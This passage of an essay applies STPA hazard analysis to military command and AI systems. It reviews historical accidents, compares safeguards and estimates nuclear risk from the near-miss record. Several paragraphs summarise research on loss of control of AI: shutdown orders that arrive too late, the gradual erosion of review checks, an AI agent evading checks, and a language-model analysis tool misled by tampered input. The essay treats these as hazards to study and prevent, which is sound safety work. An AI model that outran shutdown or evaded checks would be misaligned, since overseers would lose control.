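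The results still depend on what people know. The analysis does not estimate how often commanders need the link or prove that the chosen minimum is enough. If technicians had quietly been using spare capacity to repair equipment remotely, the analysts would discover this only by asking them.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Both helped develop the method, so outside trials would carry more weight. Slides by Kim describe a trial at Japan's space agency in which STPA found everything in an earlier analysis of an unmanned spacecraft and some additional design flaws, but Leveson and Thomas co-authored that study too. Analysts seem to need the most help with the step in which they look for causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of this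 step, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to find.

### Hazard analysis of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have recently applied these methods to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They note that a hazard could arise even if every AI in the system behaved exactly as its developers trained it to. They expect badly timed commands to be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI can work at very different speeds.

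Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give an example of bad timing. They studied a coding agent at an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. One unsafe action was a shutdown order that arrived after the agent had done harm. The alert might have waited in a queue, or the company's procedure might have taken too long. Using a second method, which checks published plans for gaps, they found that the documents included somebody with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it.

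Carlucci and colleagues used a third method to look for slow decline, which ordinary variations in people's work can cause even when every control works as designed. Over several months, exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers has to check more code. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the checks at once. ARPANET's operators made such a change when they switched off a memory check that kept raising false alarms. A military headquarters could weaken its checks in a similar way if its software proposed more targets each month to the same number of staff.

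Controllers that learn by trial and error may have no separate parts to diagram. In *RL-STPA*, a project with US Army funding, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead divide the task into stages and test each under worsening conditions. In simulation, their delivery drone got past a single tree in 100 per cent of flights without wind, 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second and 55 per cent at 9. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That limit is generous, because the drone failed in one flight in 20 at that speed and came closer to the tree than the rules allowed even in still air. The samples were also small. A drone that succeeds in all of 20 flights could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

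Decision-support systems have their own problems. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies a related method to an imaginary AI assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If its advice keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controllers may start to ignore it or to follow it without understanding it. These responses call for opposite remedies, so a designer needs to know which is happening. The paper suggests watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the advice.

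Language models can also perform the hazard analysis, which creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds that it could email a report while errors remained unresolved, or let a tampered description of the system influence the results.

All this work has limits that matter for military AI. Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard, and they don't address whether an AI system has the right goals. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists of hazards from the same documents. They do not rank their hazards because no public data show how often any of them occurs. Their method for slow decline also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the checks, so it would be unreliable for an AI agent that was evading them.

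### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Where it helped or would have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | NORAD, where the sensors showed no missiles; GPS users with their own atomic clocks | Amazon, where the address was missing, not misleading |
| Validity checks | GPS, where the data had expired; ARPANET, where stored reports had lost digits; Amazon, where the plan was out of date | The stock market, where every order was valid |
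| Limits on rate | The stock market, if the seller had slowed down as prices fell; ARPANET, if routing reports had a capped share of processor time | NORAD, where one false message was enough to start an alert |
| Staged changes | GPS, if operators had checked one satellite before updating the rest | ARPANET, where the fault did not come from an update |
| Out-of-band control | ARPANET, whose engineers could not reach most nodes | Patriot, where the crews already had control |
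| A human decision | NORAD, where the bombers stayed on the ground; Amazon, during the repairs | The Tornado, whose attackers had a minute and little information |

Validity checks would have stopped the most accidents at the source, and they usually take little work to add. But their value is easy to overestimate in hindsight, because the right check is easy to name once the error is known. Independent evidence can expose a wider range of errors, including ones that nobody foresaw. It also largely explains why the officers at NORAD did better than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The NORAD officers had sensor data that contradicted the warning, while the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the software's label against.

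Staged changes and rate limits give people more time to catch a failure, but this helps only if they use that time. The GPS error spread for more than eight hours without the control station noticing, and at Rogers the software rated the risk of a later stage too low because the early stages had succeeded. Both measures also delay urgent work such as security patches.

Leveson and colleagues prefer removing a hazard to adding backups and protection systems, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. NORAD removed a hazard when it took the missile counts out of its test message. For the radio planner, the equivalent would be a separate orders channel that the software could not reallocate. Because that channel would sit idle most of the time, someone would eventually propose using it for sensor data.

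### What 80 years without a catastrophe show

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and no accident has started a nuclear war. Suppose that the chance of such a war, p, is the same every year and independent of other years. The chance of 80 quiet years is then (1 − p)⁸⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

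The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a risk above about 3.7 per cent a year, or one war every 27 years on average, but it is consistent with much smaller risks that are still alarming. The chance of 80 years without such a war would be 45 per cent if the annual risk were 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. A risk ten times lower makes the observed history only about twice as likely. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without such a war.

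The assumptions are also doubtful, because the risk is probably much higher in a crisis than in a calm year. Borning (1987) asked what dangers arise when one or both sides put their nuclear forces on alert. The technology has changed too, and for AI-assisted command, two years without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 78 per cent on the annual risk, which is almost no information. An accidental war that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back would see no such war, whatever the risk had been. How much to correct for this is disputed, and the correction is smaller for wars that many people would survive.

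Counting more near misses adds data but does not lower the upper bound on the yearly risk of war. That risk is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that one leads to war. With 100 near misses in 80 years and no war, the upper bound on that chance is about 3 per cent, and there are 1.25 near misses a year, which gives a yearly bound of about 3.7 per cent. With 1,000 near misses, the bound for each is about 0.3 per cent, but there are 12.5 a year, so the yearly bound is again about 3.7 per cent.

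The details of each near miss are more useful than the number of near misses. In June 1980 the bombers never left the ground, and many more decisions would have been needed before an attack. In 1983 fewer safeguards may have remained after the alarm that Petrov judged to be false. If the same check stops every false alarm, its failure would matter far more than a long record of successes suggests. Estimating the chance of that failure still takes judgement, and Perrow's followers and the high-reliability researchers disagree on this too.

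Sources give very different totals, but these do not necessarily conflict, because each source counts something different. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four serious false alarms besides the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Near Misses*, a popular account from Aspects of History, finds nine accidental near-launches in the Cold War. Brzezinski counted seven false alarms between 1960 and 1978, while the Senate investigators' figures for 18 months range from four threat assessment conferences to 3,703 routine ones. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

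Secrecy makes the known total too low. The National Security Archive writes that some false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis were virtually unknown, and Aspects of History says that officials at first covered up all nine of its cases. Most of the public cases are American, probably more because of open archives than worse equipment. The people who know most about an incident may also have careers or budgets to protect, as Sagan argued. Retelling could also lead to double counting, since the night-time call to Brzezinski appears in accounts of both the 1979 and 1980 alarms.

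Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of faults inside its own computers and communications equipment, so nobody could count those earlier faults even if the archives were opened.
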